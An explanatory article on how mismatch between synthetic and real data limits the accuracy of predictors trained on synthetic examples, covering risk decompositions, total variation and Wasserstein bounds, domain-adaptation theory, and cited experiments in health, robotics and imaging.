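# Learning from synthetic data: how mismatch between generated and real inputs limits the accuracy of learned predictors

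## What does it mean to learn from synthetic data, and how is the error measured?

Synthetic data are examples that a computer program generates, rather than ones that people or instruments record in the world. In machine learning, one program generates patient records, photographs or robot movements, and a second program learns from these to make predictions about real ones. The generated examples never match the real ones exactly, and some of the differences cause wrong predictions.

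The learning itself follows the ordinary pattern of supervised learning. Each example pairs an input x, such as a person's age, weight and cholesterol, with a label y, such as whether that person has had a heart attack. A predictor f is a rule that gives a predicted label f(x) for every input, and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores that prediction against the true label. For yes-or-no labels the usual loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For numbers it is often the squared difference. Whoever trains the predictor first fixes a model class F, the set of candidate rules, for example all linear rules. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) then picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

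f̂ = the f in F that minimizes (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula doesn't depend on where the examples came from, so ERM works the same way on generated records as on real ones. It fits patterns that appear only in the generated records as closely as patterns that also hold in real data.

### Where the data come from, and why people use them

In the most familiar case, a generative model supplies both inputs and labels. Such a model is fitted to real examples so that it can produce new ones like them. In *SynthCraft*, Callender, Boyd and colleagues (2026) fitted four of these generators to about 2,900 respondents of NHANES, a US health survey, then trained predictors on the synthetic respondents to identify who would report a heart attack. The attraction is privacy, since researchers who cannot access medical records may still be able to work with synthetic patients. The World Economic Forum's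 *Synthetic Data* (2025) gives the example of statistical offices, which have the same difficulty with census-like records.

A simulator doesn't have to be fitted to real examples, because it computes from geometry and physics what a camera would show and how objects would move. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), a robotics project, a simulator produced 1.7 million demonstrations of tasks such as picking up an object and putting it in a container. The inputs were camera images with an instruction, and the labels were movements generated by a scripted planner. A robot arm trained only on these demonstrations succeeded in 79.2% of real tabletop trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data. The project used simulation to reduce cost, because a person has to steer the robot through every real demonstration.

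Synthetic data can also consist of real inputs with labels from a model. Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion web pages this way, by topic, quality and other properties, to build *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). A language model with 32 billion parameters labelled 104.6 million pages. A model with half a billion parameters learned from a sample of those labels and then labelled the whole collection, working 50 times faster than the large model. Its average agreement with two reference annotators, which were also language models, was 0.72, against 0.74 for the large model. On one category, text-extraction errors, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.27 on a random sample of pages. Using a smaller model can save a lot of money. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling FineWeb-Edu, another web collection, entirely with a large model would cost about $46 million.

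The remaining common reason to use synthetic data is that real data is scarce. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) lists scarcity with data access and under-representation among the problems that people hope synthetic data will solve. For example, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, had 2,452 real chest X-rays of Asian patients for training and generated 97,903 more.

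### Two distributions

Let the real distribution P be the distribution of inputs and labels on which the predictor will be used, and let the synthetic distribution Q be the one that the generator or simulator produces. Each consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule that gives the probability of each label for a given input, so P and Q can differ in two ways. Under input mismatch, some kinds of input are more or less common in the synthetic data than in reality. Statisticians call this covariate shift when the labelling rule stays the same. Under label mismatch, the same input has different label probabilities under P and Q.

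The health survey shows both input mismatch and label mismatch. PATE-GAN, a generator with a mathematical privacy guarantee, produced severe input mismatch. Its synthetic population had a median body mass index of 19.8, compared with 28.4 among the real respondents, and was 88% non-Hispanic White, compared with 61% in the survey. A second generator, a diffusion model, matched the real inputs much better, with a median body mass index of 27.6. In its records, however, the odds of a heart attack fell by 11% with each extra unit of body mass index, other variables being equal. In the real records they rose by 2%, an increase small enough to be chance. This points to label mismatch, which a check of the inputs alone would have missed.

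Holding the inputs fixed isolates the effect of label mismatch. *Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Li Liang and colleagues, 2025) did this with recordings of English in ten African accents. The smallest version of the speech recognizer Whisper transcribed the recordings and was then trained on its own transcripts. Its word error rate, roughly the number of corrections needed per hundred words, averaged 89.3, compared with 62.6 when the same model was trained on human transcripts of the same speech. The labels account for this gap of about 27 points, but the results varied widely by accent. For the Igbo and Twi accents, the machine transcripts gave the lower error, which suggests that the individual figures are quite noisy.

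### Risk on real data

The risk of a predictor is its average loss on a stated distribution:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]  and  R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where E_P means the average over examples from P. ERM on synthetic data drives down R_Q, but the user cares about R_P. Even the best possible predictor, f*, makes errors when labels are partly random, so the quantity to explain is the excess risk, R_P(f) − R_P(f*). If one label in five is unpredictable noise, f* has a risk of 0.20, and a predictor with a risk of 0.25 has an excess risk of 0.05.

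The standard experiment is to train on synthetic data and test on real data, ideally on real examples that the generator has not used either. This estimates R_P(f̂). Outside simulations nobody knows f*, so experimenters usually compare f̂ with a predictor of the same kind trained on real data. Callender and colleagues scored their predictors by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. A logistic regression trained on real respondents reached 0.818. Predictors trained on data from the two best generators reached 0.797 and 0.781. The survey had only 122 heart attacks and the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the true loss might be larger than the measured difference or close to zero.

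Any such score applies only to one particular P. Moroianu and colleagues trained one X-ray classifier on 66,000 real images and another on 565,000 generated ones. On test images from the collection used to train the generator, the classifier trained on real images had the higher AUC, 0.772 to 0.756, despite its smaller training set. On a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, the classifier trained on synthetic images scored higher, 0.702 to 0.661. It also scored higher on two of the other three outside collections, with no clear difference on the last. The generated set had a more even mix of sexes and ethnic groups, which may be the reason, but it was also far larger, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

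### Splitting the excess risk

The excess risk has three parts, and only one of them depends on the number of synthetic examples. This is why using eight times as many images did not close the gap on the first collection.

Let f_Q be the candidate in F with the lowest risk under Q, and f_P the candidate in F with the lowest risk under P. In the ordinary case, ERM approaches f_Q as synthetic data grow without limit, and would approach f_P with unlimited real data. Adding and subtracting R_P(f_Q) and R_P(f_P) changes nothing in the total and gives

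R_P(f̂) − R_P(f*) = [R_P(f̂) − R_P(f_Q)] + [R_P(f_Q) − R_P(f_P)] + [R_P(f_P) − R_P(f*)]

The first bracket is the sampling error, which arises because f̂ is learned from n synthetic examples and not from all of Q. The second is the mismatch floor, which is the real risk of the best predictor in the class for synthetic data minus the real risk of f_P, the predictor one would choose with unlimited real data. It cannot be negative, because f_P has the lowest real risk in the class by definition. The last bracket is the limit of the model class, and it is zero when the class is well-specified, meaning that F contains f*.

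Only f̂ depends on n, and it appears only in the first bracket. More synthetic data bring f̂ closer to f_Q, but f_Q may itself predict real labels poorly.

In a made-up example, half of all real journeys on a route take place at rush hour and last 34 minutes on average. The other half average 26 minutes, so the overall mean is 30. A simulator produces the right share of rush-hour journeys but makes every journey 3 minutes too long, and its journey times have a variance of 100. The loss is the squared error. One model class predicts a single number for all journeys, and ERM sets that number to the mean of the n simulated times. The expected sampling error is 100/n, the mismatch floor is 3² = 9, and the limit of the class is 4² = 16, because the rush-hour and off-peak means each differ from the overall mean by 4 minutes. A richer class predicts one number for rush hour and another for the rest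 of the day.

| Model class | Simulated journeys | Sampling error | Mismatch floor | Limit of the class | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 100 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 26 |
| One number | 10,000 | 0.01 | 9 | 16 | 25.01 |
| Two numbers | 100 | 1.7 | 9 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Two numbers | 10,000 | 0.02 | 9 | 0 | 9.02 |

In the simpler class, simulating a hundred times as many journeys reduces the error by about 1 unit out of 26. Switching to the more complex class removes 16 units but slightly increases the sampling error, because each number is now estimated from half the data. An error of 9 units remains in both classes because the simulator's labels are wrong for every input.

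The first bracket can be negative, because a small synthetic sample may by luck yield a predictor that does better on real data than f_Q does. Collecting more synthetic data then makes the predictor worse on real data. The first bracket can also stay large however many examples the generator supplies, because ERM determines f̂ only on inputs that Q produces, and f̂ need not approach f_Q on real inputs outside that range.

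### The level at which the gap settles

Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, proved a version of this for classification, with the practical yardstick in place of f*. Let ĝ be the classifier that learns from real data. Their Theorem 1 places the gap between the two classifiers' real risks within a band around the mismatch floor:

floor − Δ₁ − Δ₂ ≤ |R_P(f̂) − R_P(ĝ)| ≤ floor + Δ₁ + Δ₂

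Here Δ₁ is the probability that ĝ and f_P disagree on a new real input, and Δ₂ is the same probability for f̂ and f_Q. Under the 0-1 loss, two classifiers can have different losses on an example only if they give different answers, so their risks differ by at most the probability that they disagree. Replacing ĝ by f_P therefore changes the gap by at most Δ₁, and replacing f̂ by f_Q changes it by at most Δ₂. The gap after both replacements is the floor. If both disagreement probabilities go to zero as the two datasets grow, the gap converges to the floor, so it does not vanish when the floor is positive.

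Xu and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which they knew the real distribution. The inputs had four dimensions and came from a mixture of bell curves, and the probability of a positive label rose with the sum of the four values. They fitted four generators for tabular data to a sample of fixed size. One was a Gaussian copula, which models each column separately and then links the columns through their correlations. The other three, CTGAN, Copula GAN and a variational autoencoder, used neural networks. They then trained a linear classifier on 500 examples, doubling the number up to 32,000, with equal amounts of real and synthetic data and 100 repetitions at each size. Both disagreement probabilities fell towards zero for every generator, but the gap settled above zero, at a level that differed between generators and was lowest for the Gaussian copula.

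That ranking is probably a poor guide to other data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the copula did well because correlations describe this example effectively, which may be less true of real tables. But accuracy depends on the generator well beyond this example. *Generating synthetic genotypes using diffusion models* trained the same type of classifier on synthetic genetic data from four generators to assign people to populations. With the best generator, the classifier recovered 93% of the performance that real training data gave, and with the worst, 13%. On a second dataset, for the disease ALS, the range was narrower, from 72% to 97%, and a different generator came first.

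Lowering the floor requires a better Q, and the direct way to get one is to train the generator on more real data. When Xu and colleagues increased the generators' training sets from 500 real examples to 1,000 and 2,000, the floor tended to fall for both the linear classifier and a decision tree. Two measures of the distance between real and synthetic data fell in much the same pattern. The generator's samples cannot replace those real examples, and retraining the generator on its own samples can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety. Xu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the floor from separate measures of input and label mismatch.

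### Two ways to measure the distance between P and Q

Most of the theory starts from a single number for how far apart two distributions are, and two such numbers recur. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event A:

TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

The total variation distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 60% of real patients and 50% of synthetic patients are women, and sex is the only variable in the data, the distance is 0.1.

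The Wasserstein-1 distance measures how far one would have to move the synthetic examples to turn them into real ones. It considers every way π of pairing the probability in P with the probability in Q, and takes the pairing with the smallest average distance d between partners:

W₁(P, Q) = inf_π E_π[d(z, z′)], with z from P and z′ from Q

If every real thermometer reading is 20.0 degrees and every synthetic reading is 20.5, the Wasserstein distance is 0.5.

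The two distances can differ greatly. In the thermometer example, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because no reading occurs in both sets. Something similar may be true of generated images. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) trained a network to tell real photographs from the output of four current image generators. It separated them almost perfectly, although many of the generated pictures look photorealistic to people. That result would be consistent with a total variation distance near 1, while the Wasserstein distance could still be small. Neither distance takes the loss or the model class into account, so neither by itself gives the size of the prediction error.

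## How does a difference between two distributions become a bound on real-world error?

To turn a distance between P and Q into a limit on prediction error, one also needs a condition on the loss. For the total variation distance, it is enough that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Under the 0-1 loss, the risk of a predictor f is the probability of a single event, namely that f(x) differs from y. The total variation distance is a maximum over all events, so the two probabilities of this one cannot differ by more:

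|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The inequality also holds for other losses between 0 and 1. The average of such a loss equals the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1. Each of these probabilities differs by at most TV(P, Q) between the two distributions.

Applying the inequality twice gives a limit on the mismatch floor, R_P(f_Q) − R_P(f_P):

R_P(f_Q) ≤ R_Q(f_Q) + TV(P, Q) ≤ R_Q(f_P) + TV(P, Q) ≤ R_P(f_P) + 2 TV(P, Q)

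Switching from risk under P to risk under Q adds TV(P, Q) to the bound, and switching back adds the same amount. Between the two switches, replacing f_Q with the predictor in the class that has the lowest real risk adds nothing, because f_Q has the lowest synthetic risk in the class. The floor is therefore at most 2 TV(P, Q).

The floor can come very close to this limit. Suppose that, in a group of patients with identical records, 55% have a disease in reality and 49.9% have it in the synthetic data. The total variation distance is 0.051. The best predictor for the synthetic data predicts that everyone is healthy and is wrong for 55% of the real patients, compared with 45% for the best predictor for the real data, which predicts that everyone is ill. The floor is therefore 0.10, and the limit is 0.102.

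In this example, only the labels are mismatched. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a form of the bound that separates label mismatch from input mismatch. With unlimited synthetic data, the floor is at most twice the total variation distance between the real and synthetic input distributions, plus twice the average difference in label probability on synthetic inputs.

### The Wasserstein version

When P and Q do not overlap, the limit is 2, which is uninformative because a loss between 0 and 1 cannot produce an error above 1. The Wasserstein distance can still be small in that case, but a bound based on it needs a stronger condition on the loss. The loss must be L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving an example by a distance d changes its loss by at most L × d.

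The derivation starts from a pairing of real with synthetic examples. Within each pair, the two losses differ by at most L times the distance between the partners. Averaging over the pairs, the two risks differ by at most L times the average distance, and the best pairing makes that average equal to the Wasserstein distance:

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ L · W₁(P, Q)

If every predictor in the class meets the condition, the same three steps as before limit the floor to 2L · W₁(P, Q).

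Suppose that real journeys take exactly 34 minutes at rush hour and 26 minutes at other times, that the simulator makes every journey 3 minutes too long, and that the loss is the absolute error in minutes. If each simulated journey is paired with a real one from the same time of day, only their labels differ, by 3 minutes, so the Wasserstein distance is 3. The absolute error changes by at most one minute for each minute of change in the label, so L is 1 and the floor is at most 6 minutes. The actual floor for the two-number class is 3 minutes, because f_Q predicts 37 and 29. The total variation distance is 1, so if errors could reach 60 minutes, the total variation bound, rescaled to this loss, would allow a floor of 120 minutes.

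The 0-1 loss does not meet the Lipschitz condition, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when an input crosses the boundary between two predicted classes. Odunlami and colleagues proved that without some smoothness, even a tiny Wasserstein distance gives no guarantee about the error. The bound applies to smoother losses, such as the log loss of a predictor whose probabilities change gradually.

Classification raises another difficulty, since it is unclear how far apart two labels are. Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, avoided this by measuring the distance within each class. If synthetic data have weight w in the training mixture, and the generator reproduces the real class proportions p_y, the risk on the mixture differs from the real risk by at most

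w · L · Σ p_y W₁(P_y, Q_y)

where P_y and Q_y are the real and synthetic inputs of class y.

### Counting only differences that can cause errors

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, pointed out two weaknesses of the total variation distance. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also counts every difference between P and Q, including differences that no predictor in the class could turn into an error. They therefore compared P and Q only on the regions where two predictors in the class disagree:

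d_F(P, Q) = sup over f, f′ in F of |P(f(x) ≠ f′(x)) − Q(f(x) ≠ f′(x))|

This is half of what they call the HΔH-divergence. Their bound, leaving aside sampling error, is

R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + d_F(P, Q) + λ

where λ is the lowest sum of real and synthetic risk, R_P(g) + R_Q(g), that any single predictor g in the class can reach. Call the predictor that reaches it f_J, the best joint predictor.

To prove the bound, suppose f is wrong on a real example. Then either f_J is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_P(f) is at most R_P(f_J) + P(f ≠ f_J). The probability of disagreement P(f ≠ f_J) is at most Q(f ≠ f_J) + d_F(P, Q). On a synthetic example, f and f_J can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so Q(f ≠ f_J) is at most R_Q(f) + R_Q(f_J). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

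Leaving out any of the terms would make the inequality false. The synthetic risk is needed because a bad predictor makes errors even when P and Q are identical. To see why the divergence is needed, suppose a disease affects everyone over 70 and nobody younger. The real patients are spread evenly between 60 and 80, and the synthetic patients are all between 20 and 40. A predictor that declares everyone over 50 ill makes no errors on the synthetic patients but is wrong about half of the real ones, those between 60 and 70. λ is 0 because a threshold of 70 is right for both groups. The thresholds of 50 and 70 disagree on half of the real patients and none of the synthetic ones, so the divergence is at least 0.5, enough to cover the error. λ is needed because the generator can label inputs wrongly even when the inputs match perfectly. If it reverses every label, a predictor can have a synthetic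 risk of 0 and a real risk of 1 while the divergence is 0 and λ is 1.

One can approximate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell real inputs from synthetic ones, since higher accuracy means a larger divergence. Estimating λ is harder because it requires labelled real data, and Ben-David and colleagues noted that anyone with enough of it would have little need to train on another distribution. In their experiments, they assumed that λ was negligible. This assumption can be dangerous for synthetic data, because a generator can match the inputs well and still get the labels wrong.

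The bound is also pessimistic when even the best predictor makes errors. Suppose that P and Q are identical and that one label in five is unpredictable. The best predictor has a real risk of 0.2. The bound for it is 0.2 for the synthetic risk, 0 for the divergence and 0.4 for λ, or 0.6 in total. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, had identified this factor of 3 in an earlier version of the bound, and they derived an alternative:

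R_P(f) ≤ R_P(f_P) + E_Q[ℓ(f, f_Q)] + disc(P, Q) + E_Q[ℓ(f_Q, f_P)]

Here ℓ(f, f′) is the loss from using one predictor's output as the label for the other, and the discrepancy disc(P, Q) is the largest difference between the average of ℓ(f, f′) under P and under Q, over all pairs of predictors in the class. For the 0-1 loss, it equals d_F(P, Q). For numerical predictions, it also depends on how far apart the two predictions are. The proof requires a loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, such as absolute error. It does not cover squared error, which violates the triangle inequality.

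Setting f to f_Q makes E_Q[ℓ(f, f_Q)] zero, so the mismatch floor is at most disc(P, Q) + E_Q[ℓ(f_Q, f_P)]. In the noisy-label example, this bound is 0, which is correct. The bound from Mansour and colleagues is not always the smaller one, and they did not claim that it is.

Generated images cause a problem for both bounds when the class contains powerful neural networks. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *G2R Bound*, studied images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to separate generated images from real ones while the generator learns to make this harder. Suppose the class contains one predictor that separates the two kinds of image perfectly and another that gives the same answer for every image. These two can disagree on all real images and no generated ones, so the divergence is 1 and the bound is useless, however good the images look. Newer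 generators probably still have this problem, since Odunlami and colleagues easily told these generators' images from photographs.

The proof of the Ben-David bound suggests a remedy, because it uses only the disagreement between f and f_J. Chang and colleagues replaced the largest difference over all pairs with the difference for this one pair:

R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + |P(f ≠ f_J) − Q(f ≠ f_J)| + λ

They tested the result on three collections of small images: handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. For each, they trained a GAN on 50,000 real images and a classifier on 50,000 generated ones. To vary the input mismatch, they took images from the GAN at different points in its training. To vary the label mismatch, they changed how strongly the GAN's training penalized images that did not fit their class. The error on real images never exceeded the new bound and fell along with it,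 whereas the older bound often did not change with the error. When the labels improved, almost all of the decrease in the bound came from λ.

Computing the new bound requires labelled real test images, which could be used to measure the real error directly, so the bound's practical use is in diagnosis. A high λ suggests a problem with the labels, and a large difference in disagreement suggests a problem with the inputs.

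### When the generator has learned from the same real data

The derivations so far assume that Q is fixed before anyone collects training data. In practice, people often train a generator on their real training set and then add its output to that set, so the examples are no longer independent. Suppose ten measured journeys happen to average 31 minutes when the true mean is 30. A generator trained on them will produce journeys that also average about 31 minutes. Adding a thousand of these repeats the original sampling error, but the usual theory would treat all 1,010 journeys as independent evidence.

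Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, derived a bound for this situation. It limits the gap between a predictor's real risk and its average loss on the enlarged training set. Their main tool is stability. A learning method is β-stable if replacing one training example changes the resulting predictor's loss by at most β on any test example. With m real examples, n synthetic ones, a largest possible loss M and a synthetic weight w = n/(m + n), the gap is at most of the order of the sum of four terms:

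| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mismatch | w · M · TV(P, Q_S) |
| Sampling | M(√m + √n)/(m + n) |
| Stability of the learner | β(m√n + m log m + n log n)/(m + n) |
| Stability of the generator | M · T · m log m/(m + n) |

Constants and confidence-level factors are omitted. Q_S is the distribution the generator learned from the real dataset S. T is the largest total variation distance between the synthetic datasets generated before and after replacing one real example, so it measures how much the generator depends on single examples.

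As n grows, the sampling term and the generator's stability term go to zero, and so does the learner's stability term if β falls quickly enough. The mismatch term instead approaches M · TV(P, Q_S). Without synthetic data, the known bound on the gap is on the order of the larger of β log m and 1/√m. Synthetic data can improve on that rate only if TV(P, Q_S) shrinks faster than that as m increases.

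This condition is hard to meet. In an example from Zheng and colleagues with two bell-shaped classes, the distance did not shrink fast enough even though the generator had the correct form and only had to estimate means and variances. For GANs, the order of the bound rose from 1/√m to (log m/m)^(1/4), where m is the number of real examples. With 10,000 real examples and ignoring constants, that is an increase from 0.01 to 0.17. A larger upper bound does not prove that the error is larger, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement when real data are plentiful.

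When real data are scarce, however, the terms that synthetic data can reduce may be very large. In simulations with ten real examples and up to 100 input variables, adding synthetic data reduced the gap considerably. Zheng and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used standard augmentation, which adds altered copies such as mirror images, as a stand-in for more real data. The table gives the accuracy of one of their classifiers, ResNet50, on real test images.

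| Synthetic images added | Accuracy without standard augmentation | Accuracy with standard augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.85% | 94.69% |
| 1 million from cDCGAN, an older GAN | 85.20% | 92.63% |
| 1 million from StyleGAN2-ADA, a better GAN | 91.61% | 94.28% |
| 1 million from EDM, a diffusion model | 96.64% | 97.74% |

The GAN results fit the theory. Accuracy rose substantially when the classifier overfitted and fell slightly when it did not. The diffusion model improved accuracy in both cases. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that diffusion models approach the real distribution faster than GANs do, but they had no theorem to confirm it.

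### A bound for a few real images per class

In few-shot learning, each class has only a handful of real examples, so synthetic data have the most to offer. Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, derived a bound for this case that measures the mismatch in the predictor's outputs instead of its inputs. They divide the space of examples into K regions and consider m real and n synthetic training examples. The real risk is then at most the sum of these quantities:

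- the synthetic risk R_Q(f)
- a correction for regions that have different shares of the real and synthetic examples
- L times the output discrepancy, which is the average distance between the predictor's outputs on real and synthetic examples from the same region
- L times the local variation, which is the average difference between the output on a training example and the outputs on other examples from its region, for real and synthetic data
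- a sampling term, C(1/√m + 1/√n) · √(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)), where C is the largest possible loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails

Two distributions can be far apart and still have a small output discrepancy if the predictor responds to both in the same way. Training the predictor can change this discrepancy, but not the distance between P and Q. A predictor whose output doesn't depend on its input would have no discrepancy, but its synthetic risk would usually be high.

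The bound assumes that two examples with similar outputs have similar losses. This fails when the outputs agree but the labels differ. If 90% of real examples and 10% of synthetic ones are positive, a predictor that always answers "negative" has a synthetic risk of 0.1 and a real risk of 0.9, even though its outputs never vary and show no discrepancy between the two distributions. The bound therefore offers little protection against label mismatch.

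Nguyen and colleagues turned the output discrepancy and the local variation into training penalties. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned images, on ten image datasets. Each class had 16 real images and 500 images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that they had first adapted to the real images. Average accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 84.2% for fine-tuning on the real images alone and 86.3% for DataDream, the best earlier method. A version with 64 synthetic images per class and no adaptation of the generator reached 86.4%.

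Most of the improvement over real data alone probably came from adding synthetic images rather than from the penalties. On a collection of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 59.3% with real images only, 72.5% with synthetic images but neither penalty, and 74.3% with both penalties. On the other three collections where Nguyen and colleagues tested the method without the penalties, including them added between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points. Part of the full method's 0.7-point lead over DataDream may be chance, because the full method was run with only one random seed per collection, while the results for earlier methods were averages over three.

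### Are the bounds too loose to be useful?

The main objection to all these bounds is that they are often far above the measured error. In the few-shot experiments, nine of the ten collections used two regions per class. With two regions, 16 real images and 500 synthetic images per class, the sampling term alone is at least 0.49, regardless of the number of classes. The loss cannot exceed 1, and the measured error averaged 0.13.

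The Ben-David bound can be much looser still. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using 1,600 words and word pairs as inputs and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per type of product. With 5,000 reviews, the sampling-error term in their theorem is more than 9, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews. They wrote that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical results. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not show their bound was tight when the training set includes synthetic data.

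Minimizing a loose bound can also lead to a poor choice of how much synthetic data to use. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly et al., 2025) showed that the classical bound for training on a mixture of real and synthetic data is lowest with either no synthetic data or an unlimited amount, whereas the error in its experiments was lowest with an intermediate amount.

Defenders of the bounds reply that the bounds are meant to identify which quantities need controlling. The review experiments give this some support. Ben-David and colleagues trained on reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, and tested on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, their estimate of the divergence was well above 0.5, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than guessing. But product types with a higher estimated divergence from clothing did give higher errors, and the curves of the bound and the measured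 error had similar shapes.

The same idea has guided the design of generators. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Fake*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with an extra penalty on the distance between the average features of real and generated images. A classifier trained only on the generated images reached 70.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the generated set was as large as the real training set, and 76.0% when it was ten times as large. Yuan and colleagues also changed the captions, the visual guidance and the starting point of the generation process, so these figures don't isolate the effect of matching the distributions.

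Reducing a term in an upper bound may not reduce the error, which can lie anywhere below the bound. Abeykoon and colleagues saw this when they used two kinds of GAN to generate extra examples of rare classes. The GAN trained to minimize the Wasserstein distance consistently came closer to the real distribution than the other, but this did not reliably lead to better classification. Older oversampling methods, such as interpolating between existing examples, often did about as well.

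## When can synthetic inputs be wrong and the predictor still be right?

A large distance between real and synthetic inputs need not cause prediction error. Xu and colleagues show this with a single input x between −1 and 1. Under both P and Q, the label is positive with probability 4/5 when x is positive and 1/5 when x is negative, so only the inputs differ. Suppose 90% of real inputs are positive, compared with 10% of synthetic ones. The model class contains only two rules: predict the sign of x, or predict its opposite. Predicting the sign of x is better under both distributions, so synthetic and real data lead to the same classifier. Its real risk is 1/5, all of it from random labels, and its excess risk is zero. The total variation distance is 0.8, so the bound based on it would allow a floor of 1.6.

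The same data can give a high floor with another model class. Suppose the class contains only "always positive" and "always negative". Positive labels make up 74% of the real labels and 26% of the synthetic labels. Training on synthetic data therefore selects "always negative", which is wrong for 74% of real examples, while "always positive" is wrong for 26%. The floor is the difference between these error rates, 0.48.

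### Inputs, labels and model class in one bound

Xu and colleagues' Theorem 2 limits the floor for yes-or-no labels in a way that takes the model class into account. Let η_P(x) and η_Q(x) be the probability of a positive label at input x under P and Q. Let f*_Q be the best possible classifier for the synthetic data, as f* is for the real data. Then

floor ≤ 2D + 4√Λ · e + 4Υ

| Quantity | Aspect | Definition |
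|---|---|---|
| D | Input fidelity | The change in the average cost of departing from f*_Q when real inputs replace synthetic ones, for f_P or f_Q, whichever changes more |
| Λ | Fit of the model class | The probability, on a real input, that f_P disagrees with f* or that f_Q disagrees with f*_Q, whichever is larger |
| e | Accuracy of the label probabilities | The root mean square difference between η_Q and η_P on real inputs |
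| Υ | Direction of the labels | The average of \|η_Q − η_P\| on real inputs, counting only inputs where the two lie on opposite sides of 1/2 |

The definition of D uses the extra error, under the synthetic labels, from choosing the less likely label. If η_Q(x) is 0.9, that choice raises the probability of an error from 0.1 to 0.9, so the extra error is 0.8. In general, it is |2η_Q(x) − 1|. D compares only two averages, so it can be zero even when the input distributions are far apart.

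The proof switches from real to synthetic risk once for f_Q and once for f_P, as the proof of the total variation bound does. Each switch adds at most D for the inputs and 2√Λ · e + 2Υ for the labels. The factor √Λ appears because a label probability with the wrong size but the right direction matters only where the classifier differs from the best one.

The published theorem has Λ where its proof gives √Λ, so the theorem as published can fail. Suppose P and Q have the same inputs, and groups A and B each make up 2% of patients. In reality, everyone in A and just over half of B are ill, while in the synthetic data, just over half of A and everyone in B are ill. The class contains two classifiers, one wrong only about A and the other wrong only about B. Training on the synthetic data selects the one that is wrong about A, which gives a floor of almost 0.02. The published bound of 0.008 therefore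 fails, while the corrected bound of 0.057 holds.

### When the floor is zero

Their Corollary 1 gives conditions under which all three terms vanish. The class must contain f*, and the more likely label at every input must be the same in the synthetic data as in the real data, meaning that η_Q is above 1/2 exactly where η_P is. The floor is then zero for any distribution of synthetic inputs.

The generator's label probabilities can be far off without changing the best prediction. If 99% of real patients with some set of symptoms are ill and the generator makes it 51%, the best prediction is still "ill". In the earlier example with 55% and 49.9%, a much smaller difference produced a floor of 0.10 because the two probabilities were on opposite sides of one half. Label probabilities close to one half do increase the sampling error. At 51%, it takes nearly 7,000 synthetic examples with those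 symptoms for the majority label to be right 95% of the time.

The corollary also requires that Q determine the classifier wherever P has inputs, although its statement omits this condition. Otherwise a wrong classifier can fit the synthetic data as well as the right one, as the threshold of 50 did in the earlier disease example, where all synthetic patients were under 40. The condition holds if Q gives positive probability to every region where P does. It can also hold without such coverage if the class is restricted enough, as with the two rules based on the sign of x, where positive inputs alone would determine the prediction for negative ones.

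The floor can be zero even when the corollary doesn't apply. In another example from Xu and colleagues, real and synthetic inputs are both uniform between −1/2 and 1, and the class again contains only the two constant classifiers. The real label is positive when x is positive and negative otherwise. The generator gives a positive label to 60% of positive inputs and 80% of negative ones. Most synthetic labels are therefore wrong for negative inputs, which make up a third of the total. But two thirds of all labels are positive in both datasets, so training on either one selects "always positive". The bound from Theorem 2 is about 2.4 here, which is larger than any possible difference between two risks.

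### Testing the role of the model class

Xu and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation where they knew the correct model: the label depended on exponentials and cubes of two inputs. They trained a linear classifier on the raw inputs, on the inputs and their squares, or on the exponentials and cubes. A random forest or a neural network supplied the synthetic labels. When the synthetic inputs had the real distribution, the gap between training on real and synthetic data shrank towards zero for all three classifiers as the samples grew from 2,000 to 32,000. When the synthetic inputs were spread uniformly over the same range, the gap still shrank towards zero for the classifier that used the exponentials and cubes, but levelled off above zero for the other two.

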